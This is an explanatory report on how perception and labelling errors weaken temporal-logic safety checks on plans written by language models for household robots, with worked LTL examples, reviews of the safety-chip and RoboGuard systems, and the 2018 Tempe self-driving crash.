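# How perception errors undermine formal guarantees on robot plans

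## How a robot plan is checked and where perception enters

A robot that takes orders in everyday language often uses a large language model (LLM) to turn each command into a sequence of actions. LLMs make mistakes, so engineers have the plan checked before the robot acts on it. One kind of check comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically. An engineer writes a safety rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of events, and a program checks whether the plan obeys the rule. The robot does not carry out a plan that breaks it.

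The checking program works only on symbols. Its input is a list of statements such as "the robot is near a person", each marked true or false for each step of the plan. On a physical robot, the perception system supplies those marks. It includes the cameras and depth sensors, the software that recognises objects, and the map that stores what it has found. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the programs that AI agents write for robots and laboratories, points out that formal guarantees hold only relative to the specification and a model of the system. A program can pass verification against a correct specification and still act unsafely because the observed state was wrong.

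### A command, a plan and a rule

Take a kitchen robot with one arm, and a person sitting at the table across the room. The person says: "Put the knife away, then come here." The language model answers with four actions:

1. pick up the knife from the counter
2. drive to the drawer
3. put the knife in the drawer
4. drive to the table

The household has a rule about knives. The robot must never be near a person while it is holding one. "Near" needs a number before a machine can test it, so let it mean that the distance between the robot and the closest person is at most 1.5 m. In symbols the rule is:

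□(holding(knife) → ¬near(person))

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Holding(knife) and near(person) are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment and that the logic does not break down further. Each comes from a predicate, which has a place for an object. For example, replacing x with "person" in the predicate near(x) gives near(person).

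The rule is invented, but it resembles a published one. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) give "never touch a person while holding a knife" as an example of the rules their system derives from general safety principles. They prefer a conditional rule like this to a flat ban on touching people, which would rule out much useful work.

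Language models increasingly write the formula too. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models translate English safety rules for household tasks into temporal logic and tested whether each result was logically equivalent to a reference formula. In later results with models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no grammatical errors, but only 71.4% and 76.4% of their formulas, respectively, were equivalent to the reference. A human can catch such mistakes. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a dialogue that turns the generated formula back into English and separately shows the user the objects it refers to and the order of conditions it imposes, which the user then confirms or corrects. This is a good defence against a wrong formula, but it can't prevent wrong truth values, which arise only when the robot observes the room.

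### Always, eventually and until

The logic in the example is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula applies to a trace, a sequence σ = σ₀σ₁σ₂… in which each σᵢ is the set of atomic propositions true at step i. Three operators are used most often. The definitions below follow the tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026).

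| Operator | Symbol | Holds at step i when | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | □φ, also G φ | φ holds at step i and at every later step | □(holding(knife) → ¬near(person)) |
| eventually | ◇φ, also F φ | φ holds at step i or at some later step | ◇in(knife, drawer) |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1 | ¬near(person) U in(knife, drawer) |

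A trace σ satisfies a formula φ, written σ ⊨ φ, when φ holds at step 0. "Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". LTL also has an operator X for "at the next step".

Newcomers often misread "until" and implication. "Until" requires its second part to happen, so a robot that stays away from people forever but never puts the knife in the drawer violates the example in the last row. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a robot with an empty gripper satisfies the knife rule wherever it stands, and so does a robot that never leaves its charger.

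### Running the trace through an automaton

To check the four-step plan, the program uses a model of the robot's actions to predict truth values for future moments. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small language models to plan safely, uses the standard form of model. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Picking up the knife requires an empty gripper at the counter and makes holding(knife) true. Driving to the table makes near(person) true, because the person is sitting there. Applying the effects in order produces the trace.

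| Step | Situation | holding(knife) | near(person) | holding(knife) → ¬near(person) | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start, at the counter | false | false | true | safe |
| 1 | knife picked up | true | false | true | safe |
| 2 | at the drawer | true | false | true | safe |
| 3 | knife in the drawer | false | false | true | safe |
| 4 | at the table | false | true | true | safe |

The last column shows the automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. The kitchen rule needs only two states, "safe" and "broken". The machine starts in "safe" and moves to "broken" if it reads a set σᵢ that contains both holding(knife) and near(person). Once in "broken", it stays there. A plan passes if the machine is still in "safe" after the last step, as it is for this plan.

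Suppose the language model had put the actions in another order: pick up the knife, drive to the table, drive to the drawer, put the knife down. At step 2 both propositions are true, the machine moves to "broken", and no later action can repair the plan. The checker can report the exact step, which is useful when it sends the plan back for another attempt.

The same procedure works for far more complicated rules. Software can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts those whose run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that in practice it is usually much smaller. A four-step plan is finite, but this makes no difference for an "always" rule like the one about the knife, since any violation occurs at a specific step. For an "eventually"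 rule, the checker must also test whether the required event has happened by the time the plan ends.

A planner can also combine the automaton with a graph of the robot's possible moves and search the combination for a path that follows the rule. If the search finds none, no plan within that model can guarantee the rule, and the robot can refuse the command before it moves.

### True, reported and predicted labels

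So far the truth values have simply been there. In the formal account they come from a labelling function

L : S → 2^AP

where S is the set of possible states of the world, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. For a state s, L(s) is the set of propositions that are true in s; this set is the label of s. With only holding(knife) and near(person) in AP there are four possible labels, and only the one that contains both propositions breaks the rule.

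For propositions about distance, Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*, wrote the labelling function as L(x, M), where x is the robot's state and M is a map of landmarks. Their proposition for nearness is true when d(x, lᵢ) ≤ r, meaning the robot is within distance r of landmark i. In the kitchen, near(person) belongs to the label exactly when the closest person is at most 1.5 m from x. The robot may know its own position well, but it has only an estimate of M, which Fu and colleagues represent as a probability distribution over possible maps. A person's position is harder to estimate than a table's because people move around.

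This makes it necessary to distinguish the labels that are true from those that the software handles.

- **True labels** are L(sₜ), where sₜ is the actual state of the kitchen at step t. No component of the robot can read them.
- **Reported labels** are what perception computes from its sensor readings so far, L̂(o₀, …, oₜ). The function L̂ stands for the whole chain from camera image to "true" or "false".
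- **Predicted labels** are L(s′ₜ), where s′ₜ is a state that the planner has calculated. It begins with an estimate s′₀ of the current state and applies the action model: s′ₜ₊₁ = f(s′ₜ, aₜ), with aₜ the planned action.

Predicted labels also depend on perception, because s′₀ comes from it. If the robot's initial estimate of the person's position is wrong, the error carries into every later step, and the action model f adds errors of its own. The distinction between true and reported labels also appears in research on learning from rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces the perfect labelling function with a noisy one that returns a probability for each proposition.

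Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying out its approved plan. While it picks up the knife, the person leaves the table and goes to the fridge beside the drawer. The open fridge door hides the person from the camera until step 3.

| Step | holding(knife) | near(person), predicted | near(person), reported | near(person), true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
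| 2 | true | false | false | **true** |
| 3 | false | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | true | false | false |

At step 2 the robot stands a metre from a person with a knife in its gripper. The predicted trace satisfies the rule. So does the reported trace, because by the time the camera finds the person the knife is in the drawer. Anyone who goes through the robot's log afterwards will see no violation. (At step 4 the prediction is wrong again, since the table is now empty, but that error hurts nobody.)

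Let σ be the true trace, σ̂ the reported one and σ′ the predicted one, and let φ be the rule. A check before execution proves σ′ ⊨ φ. A check during execution proves σ̂ ⊨ φ for the steps so far. The person at the fridge cares about σ ⊨ φ, which neither result implies without an extra premise, such as that the labels match the true ones at every step. That premise is a factual claim about cameras, software and moving people, so someone has to test it by measurement because logic cannot establish it.

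Even with perfect perception, predictions about a plan's execution can be wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the simulator supplies the labelling function, so sensor errors play no part. Of the high-level plans that GPT-5.5 wrote, 89.9% satisfied the safety rules. When the agents' detailed actions ran in the simulator, the safe share was 67.3%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 91.9% and 55.0%. The two stages used different sets of tasks, and the second applied more detailed physical rules, so the difference between the percentages does not measure prediction error. The results still suggest that a plan that satisfies the safety rules when checked can become unsafe in execution, even when every label is correct.

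### How a robot obtains its labels

One common source is a scene graph, a stored map whose nodes are objects, people and places and whose edges are relations such as "on" or "in". To evaluate near(person), the robot looks up every node of type "person", computes the distance from itself to each, and compares the smallest with 1.5 m. To evaluate holding(knife), it can check for an edge between the gripper and the knife. Unlike a camera image, the graph covers parts of the house that the robot cannot currently see, which a planner needs. But the graph records earlier observations, and the kitchen may have changed since.

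If the graph contains no person, the lookup returns nothing, but the checker still needs a truth value. Planning software commonly makes the closed-world assumption, under which anything not recorded as true counts as false. Labelling functions are usually defined the same way. In Tumova and colleagues' version, L marks a state with the propositions in AP that hold there, and all others are false. This is harmless in the mathematics, because L starts from the actual state of the world. Applied to a stored record, the convention turns "the robot has not seen anyone" into "nobody is there". The alternative is a third value, "unknown", which an ordinary two-valued check cannot take as input. A missing object can also cause errors before labelling starts. Taheri and colleagues' system writes rules only for objects and situations in its symbolic world, so if a knife is not recorded, the rule about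 it may never be written.

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images together with text, is a more direct way to label predicates. The robot sends it the current camera image with a question such as "Is there a person within 1.5 metres of the robot?" and uses the yes or no as the label. Adding a predicate then requires only one sentence of English and no training data. The closest evidence in Li and colleagues' survey on the accuracy of such answers concerns whether a robot has succeeded in handling an object. On a benchmark called FailBench, the best of thirteen VLM-based detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. A VLM's answer can also depend on how the task is worded. In another study in the survey, researchers showed GPT-5.1 recordings of robot tasks along with reworded versions of the instruction. For 15.3% of 613 recordings, it rated the robot's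 attempt a failure under one wording and a success under another. These numbers measure errors in judging success rather than distance, so they can't be used as the error rate of near(person), but they are reason enough not to assume that the rate is negligible.

VLMs sometimes write the rule as well. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a VLM uses its view of the scene to propose constraints with predicates such as NEAR(desk), and a perception system then works out which part of the floor each predicate covers. Linking a symbol to things and places in the robot's surroundings is called grounding. Such a system depends on perception both to determine which rules exist and to check whether the robot is following them.

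An open-vocabulary detector is somewhere between the two. It searches an image for whatever a text prompt names, such as "bread knife", while older detectors can detect only the classes fixed in their training. It returns boxes with confidence scores, and the label is "true" if some box scores above a threshold. The label near(person) also needs a depth measurement, because a box in an image doesn't give a distance.

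In *VASO*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a detector's output directly in a formula. Their wheeled robot has a function that takes the name of an object and returns "true" if YOLO, a widely used object detector, observes it. One rule, G(people_observed → X stop), requires the robot to stop at the next step whenever it observes people. Because the proposition refers to an observation, a robot that drives into a person the detector missed has still satisfied the formula. A language model also writes the labelling function in this system. *VASO* states that the guarantee is conditional on a correct mapping to propositions and lists the unverified mapping among the method's limitations.

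### The safety chip

An early and influential system of this kind came from Brown University. *Plug in the Safety Chip*, which Yang, Raman and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in May 2024, proposed a software module, the "chip", that an engineer could add to any robot with an LLM planner. Its results date from the GPT-4 period, and planners have improved a great deal since, but the design is still a clear example of the procedure described above.

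A human expert states the constraints in English. GPT-4 translates each into LTL using a fixed vocabulary of propositions, and the expert verifies the result, on the reasoning that checking a formula is easier than writing one. The system joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into a single automaton. While the robot works, the planner proposes one action at a time. The chip works out how the action would change the truth values of the propositions and updates the automaton's state. If the new state leaves no path to an accepting state, the chip blocks the action. GPT-4 then receives the constraint, the blocked action and the change in truth values, and writes an explanation that is returned to the planner as an error message. In one example, the planner proposes walking to the bathroom. It is told that the robot must enter the living room first, then that the robot must enter the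 bedroom before the living room, and it ends up with a valid route.

The researchers tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks with one to five constraints each. The "Four Room" tests used only rules about the order of visiting rooms. The "Mobile Manipulation" tests added predicates such as is_open and is_grabbed, in homes with about 105 available objects. The researchers then tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, using two tasks with up to ten constraints each. They compared it with the same planner without constraints, the same planner with the constraints in its prompt, and Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the plan as a program. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the safety rate.

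| System | Four Room | Mobile Manipulation | Spot robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% | not tested |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% | 98% / 34% |
| Code as Policies | not tested | not tested | 53% / 55% |
| Safety chip, formulas unverified | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% | not tested |
| Safety chip, formulas verified | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

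The gap widened as the number of constraints grew. With more than five constraints on the Spot robot, the planner that had them in its prompt never completed a run safely, while Code as Policies did so 40% of the time. The two chip rows in the table differ only in whether an expert had checked the formulas. Safety was 16 percentage points lower with the unchecked formulas in one test and 6 points lower in the other. The experiment therefore measured the harm from wrong formulas, but it included no similar comparison for wrong truth values.

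In VirtualHome the truth values came from the simulator, which stores the location and state of every object, so reported and true labels were identical by construction. The Spot tests took place in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks, stored in a graph that the robot had scanned, and the systems had access to the objects' states. Yang and colleagues write that violations can be detected in advance "assuming we have perfect truth value functions and transition model", or, in this report's terms, perfect reported labels and a perfect action model. They define an unsafe run as one that enters an invalid state of the automaton. Because the automaton receives only the reported labels, a wrong label could have hidden a violation without lowering the safety rate. If someone walks in after the scan, the graph has no node for them, and unless the robot updates it, the closed-world assumption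 makes near(person) false at every step of the plan.

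## Finding the propositions whose errors are dangerous

Only some labeling errors hide a violation. If the kitchen robot mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, it only wastes time keeping the knife away from the coat. If it mistakes a person for a coat, it may carry the knife right up to them while the checker reports no violation. Both are errors in near(person), but only the second is dangerous, meaning that it makes a rule appear satisfied when it is broken in the world. An engineer can work out from the formula alone which kind of error is dangerous for each proposition.

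### Moving the negations inwards

The procedure has three steps.

1. Replace every implication α → β with ¬α ∨ β, where ∨ means "or". The two formulas are equivalent.
2. Move every negation inwards, using the replacements in the table below, until ¬ stands only in front of atomic propositions. Logicians call the result negation normal form.
3. Go through the propositions in the result. Where a proposition appears negated, a false negative is dangerous. Where it appears unnegated, a false positive is dangerous. If it appears both ways, so are both errors.

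| Expression | Replacement |
|---|---|
| ¬¬α | α |
| ¬(α ∧ β) | ¬α ∨ ¬β |
| ¬(α ∨ β) | ¬α ∧ ¬β |
| ¬□α | ◇¬α |
| ¬◇α | □¬α |
| ¬(α U β) | ¬α R ¬β |

Here ∧ means "and", and R is the "release" operator. The formula γ R δ requires δ to hold up to and including the first step at which γ holds, or forever if γ never holds. Verification software often does this rewriting anyway. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (2026) uses the same replacements for "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" as a preparatory step for formulas about continuous signals.

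The rewriting is worth doing even for a short rule. An engineer might write the kitchen rule as ¬◇(holding(knife) ∧ near(person)), "it never happens that the robot holds a knife near a person". Both propositions look unnegated. Moving the negation inwards gives □¬(holding(knife) ∧ near(person)) and then

□(¬holding(knife) ∨ ¬near(person))

which is also what the version with the arrow becomes. Both propositions appear negated, so the dangerous errors are false negatives: missing the knife or missing the person.

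Counting negations gives the same answer without any rewriting. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) defines an occurrence of a proposition as having positive polarity if it lies within an even number of negations, and negative polarity otherwise. The left side of an implication counts as one extra negation. A proposition that occurs with both polarities has mixed polarity. "Exactly one of p and q" abbreviates (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q), so both propositions are mixed even though each appears only once in the short form. "If and only if" also makes both propositions mixed, so for a rule such as "the door is locked if and only if nobody is home", both kinds of error are dangerous in both propositions.

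*MT* (2021), a paper on planning paths for several robots, treats unnegated propositions as tasks to complete and negated ones as constraints to respect. Intuitively, the dangerous mistakes are believing that an unfinished task is done and failing to notice that the robot has violated a constraint.

### Why errors in the other direction are safe

A literal is a proposition or its negation. A formula in negation normal form consists of literals joined by "and", "or" and the temporal operators. With any of these connectives, making one part true at more steps cannot turn the whole from true to false. For example, making α true at more steps can make "always α" true but cannot make it false.

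Suppose that perception makes no errors in the dangerous direction. If it reports ¬near(person), for instance, then nobody is near, because there are no false negatives. Every literal that is true in the reported trace σ̂ is then also true in the true trace σ, which may contain other true literals too. So if σ̂ ⊨ φ, then σ ⊨ φ. The same argument works for the predicted trace.

This makes the premise behind a guarantee easier to meet, because the labels can differ from the world as long as none is wrong in the dangerous direction. False detections of people don't affect whether the kitchen robot keeps the knife rule, although frequent ones would make the robot much less appealing to own.

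The converse is false, since many errors in the dangerous direction don't hide a violation. For example, a robot with an empty gripper can overlook everyone in the house without breaking the knife rule.

### More rules, and a table

"Do not enter until the room is clear" becomes ¬in(robot, room) U clear(room), which is already in negation normal form. Because in(robot, room) is negated, the dangerous error is a position estimate that puts the robot in the hallway after it has crossed the threshold. For clear(room), which is not negated, the dangerous error is calling an occupied room clear.

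Few robots detect "clear" directly, however. They detect people, and the software marks the room as clear when the detector finds nobody. A false positive for clear(room) is then a false negative of the person detector. The engineer has to trace each proposition back to the component that produces it and work out which of that component's errors is dangerous, because it may be the opposite of the dangerous error in the proposition itself.

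The goal "eventually the stove is off", ◇off(stove), has one unnegated proposition, and the danger is a false positive.

For a case of mixed polarity, suppose the robot hands someone a cup of tea. Let grasped(cup) mean that the person has hold of the cup. The robot may release the cup only if the person has hold of it, and it must never pull on the cup while they do:

□(¬release(cup) ∨ grasped(cup)) ∧ □(¬pull(cup) ∨ ¬grasped(cup))

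Each rule alone has just one dangerous error for grasped(cup). Together they have two. The engineer should therefore apply the procedure to all the robot's rules joined by "and", and repeat it whenever someone adds a rule. (Release(cup) and pull(cup) are the robot's own commands, which its software knows without looking.)

| Rule | Proposition | Dangerous error | What the checker concludes | What happens in the world |
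|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never near a person with a knife | holding(knife) | false negative | The gripper holds no knife, so any position is fine | The robot carries a knife up to someone |
| Never near a person with a knife | near(person) | false negative | Nobody is within 1.5 m | The robot holds a knife beside a person it has missed |
| No entry until the room is clear | in(robot, room) | false negative | The robot is still waiting outside | It is already in the room with someone |
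| No entry until the room is clear | clear(room) | false positive | The wait is over | The robot drives into an occupied room |
| Eventually the stove is off | off(stove) | false positive | The goal is reached | The burner stays on |
| Handing over tea | grasped(cup) | false positive | The robot may let go | The cup falls |
| Handing over tea | grasped(cup) | false negative | The robot may pull the cup back | It tugs hot tea out of someone's hand |

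The operators also determine how long an error matters. Under an "always" rule, if the detector misses a person in one camera frame, the violation goes undetected in that frame, but the next frame may reveal it. Under "until" and "eventually", a single false positive ends the obligation permanently. The formula ¬in(robot, room) U clear(room) restricts nothing after clear(room) first holds, so after one false positive the robot may enter at any later time, even if later frames show a person inside. The rule □(in(robot, room) → clear(room)) is stricter because it requires the room to be clear at every step the robot spends there. A false positive is still the dangerous error, but it has to persist to keep the violation hidden.

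The procedure can find only propositions that are in the formula. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. If the rule is about the distance between the arm and the pitcher, the cord can drag the pitcher off the table even though every label is correct at every step.

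### Finding the steps where a label matters

A second test shows at which steps of a plan a label matters. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes it as a way to find faulty specifications. The test puts the formula in negation normal form, replaces one occurrence of a literal with "false", and checks the trace again. If the trace still passes, it did not need that occurrence, and it satisfies the formula vacuously.

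Replacing ¬near(person) with "false" reduces the rule to □¬holding(knife). The predicted trace of the four-step kitchen plan violates this reduced rule at steps 1 and 2, when the knife is in the gripper, so the plan passes at those steps only because near(person) is false. Replacing ¬holding(knife) with "false" reduces the rule to □¬near(person), which fails at step 4, where the plan passes only because the knife is in the drawer. At steps 0 and 3 both literals are true, so a single wrong label could not hide a violation. The person who went to the fridge was beside the drawer at step 2, one of the two steps at which the label for near(person) had to be right. Tests of the person detector should therefore include many images taken while the robot is holding something.

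Chip designers have long treated a vacuous pass as a warning. Armoni and colleagues give the example of the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which passes vacuously in any system where nobody ever sends a request. They report that at IBM's Haifa laboratory, about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) concludes more generally that a successful run does not necessarily guarantee the intended requirement. *LASA* (2025), which uses a language model to write properties for checking hardware, also guards against vacuous passes.

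In a home, a vacuous pass is often harmless because nobody is there, but the robot's software gets the same result when the camera has missed everyone. A useful log would therefore distinguish "passed, nearest recorded person 4 m away" from "passed, no person recorded".

### When a missing record counts as "false"

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out that a map of the house does not have to follow the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as false. Following it is a design decision, and a bad one for negated propositions, where "false" is the dangerous value. If the robot has no record of a person, near(person) is false and the knife rule is satisfied, even if someone is nearby. For an unnegated proposition, "false" is the cautious value. If the robot has no record of the stove, off(stove) is false and the goal stays open.

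So the choice of names matters. If the engineer's vocabulary contains on(stove) instead of off(stove), the goal becomes ◇¬on(stove). This means the same thing in the world, but a robot that has never looked at the stove now satisfies it immediately.

The engineer can also use this to improve the kitchen rule. Let area_clear be true only if the robot has observed all the floor within 1.5 m of itself in the last second and found nobody there. The rule becomes

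□(¬holding(knife) ∨ area_clear)

Without a recent observation, area_clear is false and the robot is not allowed to hold the knife. This protects people the robot has not looked for, but not a person in full view of the camera whom the detector fails to recognise.

An unnegated proposition loses its protection if the software fills in its value from the plan. For example, the action model makes off(stove) true after the action of turning the knob, whether or not the knob moved. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so its appearance doesn't show whether any paint remains, and a task record marked "cleaned" doesn't establish that the paint is gone. They argue that a restriction should stay active until the robot has evidence that it no longer applies,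 such as a new observation or a valid confirmation.

### Rules that lose parts when the map does

So far the formula has been fixed and only its labels could be wrong. Some systems build the formula from the map, which lets perception errors change the rule itself. Let P be the set of people in the scene graph, and suppose the household rule covers each of them:

⋀ₚ∈P □(holding(knife) → ¬near(p))

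The large ∧ joins one copy of the rule for every person p in P. If the graph omits one of two people, the rule protects only the other. If the graph contains no people, there are no copies to join, and logic treats an empty "and" as true. Every plan then satisfies the rule, including one in which the robot drives around the house with a knife held out in front.

A missing part of the graph is harder to notice than a wrong label. The label near(person) has a value at every step, which someone can later check against a video. If a person is missing from the graph, there is no proposition about them to check. An audit of near(p) for everyone in the graph could therefore show perfect accuracy even if the robot overlooked half the family. Engineers need to measure separately how often the graph leaves people out.

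The polarity procedure still works if the engineer writes "is in the graph" as a separate proposition, recorded(x). In the requirement "For every x, if the graph records x as a person, the robot does not hold a knife near x", recorded(x) is on the left of an implication. It therefore counts as negated, and a false negative is dangerous. The requirement "the graph records some x that is a fire extinguisher within reach" uses recorded(x) unnegated, so a false positive is dangerous and an empty graph leads to the cautious answer.

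### RoboGuard

A published system in which perception determines the rules is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed to check the plans of robots that a language model controls. An engineer gives it a description of the robot's commands and some general rules in English. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a scene graph of regions and objects, with people among the objects. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, reads the general rules and the graph and writes constraints in LTL. (The experiments used GPT-4o for this, a model several generations old by now.)

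The atomic propositions pair the robot's commands with nodes in the graph. If the only command is goto and the map has two regions, the propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). Like the safety chip, RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and" and checks the plan with an automaton. The joined formula is called φ_safe. If the plan passes, it is used. Otherwise, RoboGuard falls back on φ_safe itself. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result is always safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever plan was proposed.

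The proof does not depend on how many constraints there are. In a demonstration on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, the planner was instructed to find a person and collide with them. At first the map was empty and the list of safety specifications read "None", and RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, the language model wrote the constraint ¬goto(person), and RoboGuard stopped the robot from driving to them.

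The constraints can change while the robot is moving, which is a real strength because a list fixed at the start would have stayed empty. But the demonstration also shows how much the guarantee depends on the mapping software. Until the person appears in the graph, φ_safe contains nothing about them, so every plan satisfies it and the proof still holds. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate, up-to-date world model as a requirement. They write that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures, and that addressing this requires safeguards in perception.

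Even when the person is in the graph, the constraint □¬goto(person_1), another example in the paper, only forbids the robot from executing a goto command with person_1 as its destination. The robot's own software issues its commands, so the label goto(person_1) is almost never wrong, but it does not measure how far the robot is from the person.

Suppose RoboGuard is used in the kitchen, and the shortest way from the counter to the drawer goes past the table where person_1 is sitting. The plan is goto(counter), pick up the knife, goto(drawer). No command has person_1 as its destination, so □¬goto(person_1) holds at every step. But goto takes the most efficient path, so the robot carries the knife past the person's chair. The constraint would hold even if the plan included goto(table). The robot also drives to the region of any object it inspects, so inspect(person_1) would need its own constraint.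 *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* draws the general distinction between requirements like reaching the sofa while avoiding a region and merely ending at the sofa.

A rule about how the robot travels to its destination needs a proposition such as near(person_1), which must be evaluated throughout the drive. This brings back the label errors that goto(person_1) avoided. A lower-level controller can keep the robot at a distance from people instead, but it also has to detect them. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be the wrong language where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, and RoboGuard's design allows for a different language.

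### The cost of caution

Always assuming the worst can't replace this analysis, because it can prevent the robot from doing its task. A proposition that appears only negated or only unnegated has a cautious value, such as "true" for near(person) or "false" for off(stove). But fixing near(person) at "true" turns the kitchen rule into □¬holding(knife), so the robot can never pick up the knife, even to put it away.

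In practice, an engineer would choose a less extreme option, such as lowering the confidence threshold at which the detector reports a person. The robot then misses fewer people but stops more often for coats. RoboGuard also required a compromise, and its prompt for the language model that writes the constraints includes the instruction "do not be too conservative".

Needless stops waste time, and Tsai and colleagues argue that stopping can also be unsafe, because a robot that abandons a task may still be holding a load or be responsible for a process it has started. A robot carrying a full container, for example, first has to set it down somewhere. A kitchen robot that freezes whenever someone might be near could stop with a knife in its gripper, perhaps in a doorway that people use. Putting the knife down would be better, but this takes time and a free surface within reach. Tsai and colleagues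 use hypothetical household cases to show that stopping can do harm, but they don't measure how often it does.

A proposition with mixed polarity has no cautious value. If the robot assumes that grasped(cup) is true, it may let go of a cup that nobody else is holding. If it assumes that grasped(cup) is false, it may pull the cup out of someone's hand. The engineer can split the proposition in two, so that the robot releases the cup only when it is sure the person is holding it, and pulls only when it is sure they are not. Each new proposition has a cautious value. When the robot is unsure, though, it may do neither and keep holding the cup while the person holds it too. The worse the robot's perception is, the more often this will happen.

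## Accidents that began with a wrong classification

The machines in this section are two self-driving cars and an industrial robot arm. None is known to have followed a plan checked in temporal logic. The cars are useful because they recorded how their software interpreted the scene, often to a hundredth of a second, and investigators compared those records with what happened in the street. The formulas below are simplified LTL versions of rules that the investigators describe in words.

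### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

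The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not on the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
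| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully on its path | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully on its path | alarm, start of a gradual slowdown |

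The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to travel along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

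The software's prediction was wrong in both situations. Just after a change of class, it had no history of the pedestrian's movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, the goal it assigned to those classes. A correct classification might have helped. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it classified them as pedestrians continuously.

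Let on_path(x) mean that object x is going to be where the car is going. The rule is then roughly

□(on_path(x) → X avoid)

where "avoid" means braking or steering away. The proposition on_path(x) is on the left of the implication, so the dangerous error is a false negative, and this one lasted from the first detection until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car had detected an object all that time. An engineer who tested only whether the sensors had noticed something on the road would have found no fault.

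A check of the plan alone would have passed it, because the plan was to continue in the right-hand lane and the software predicted that nothing would enter that lane. Even the plan made 1.5 seconds before the impact was valid for the scene the software had recorded, in which the car could pass a stationary object on the right. But the woman was walking from left to right, so this manoeuvre would have taken the car in the direction she was going.

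The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, although she received no alert to do so. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

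After the second had passed, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent this collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

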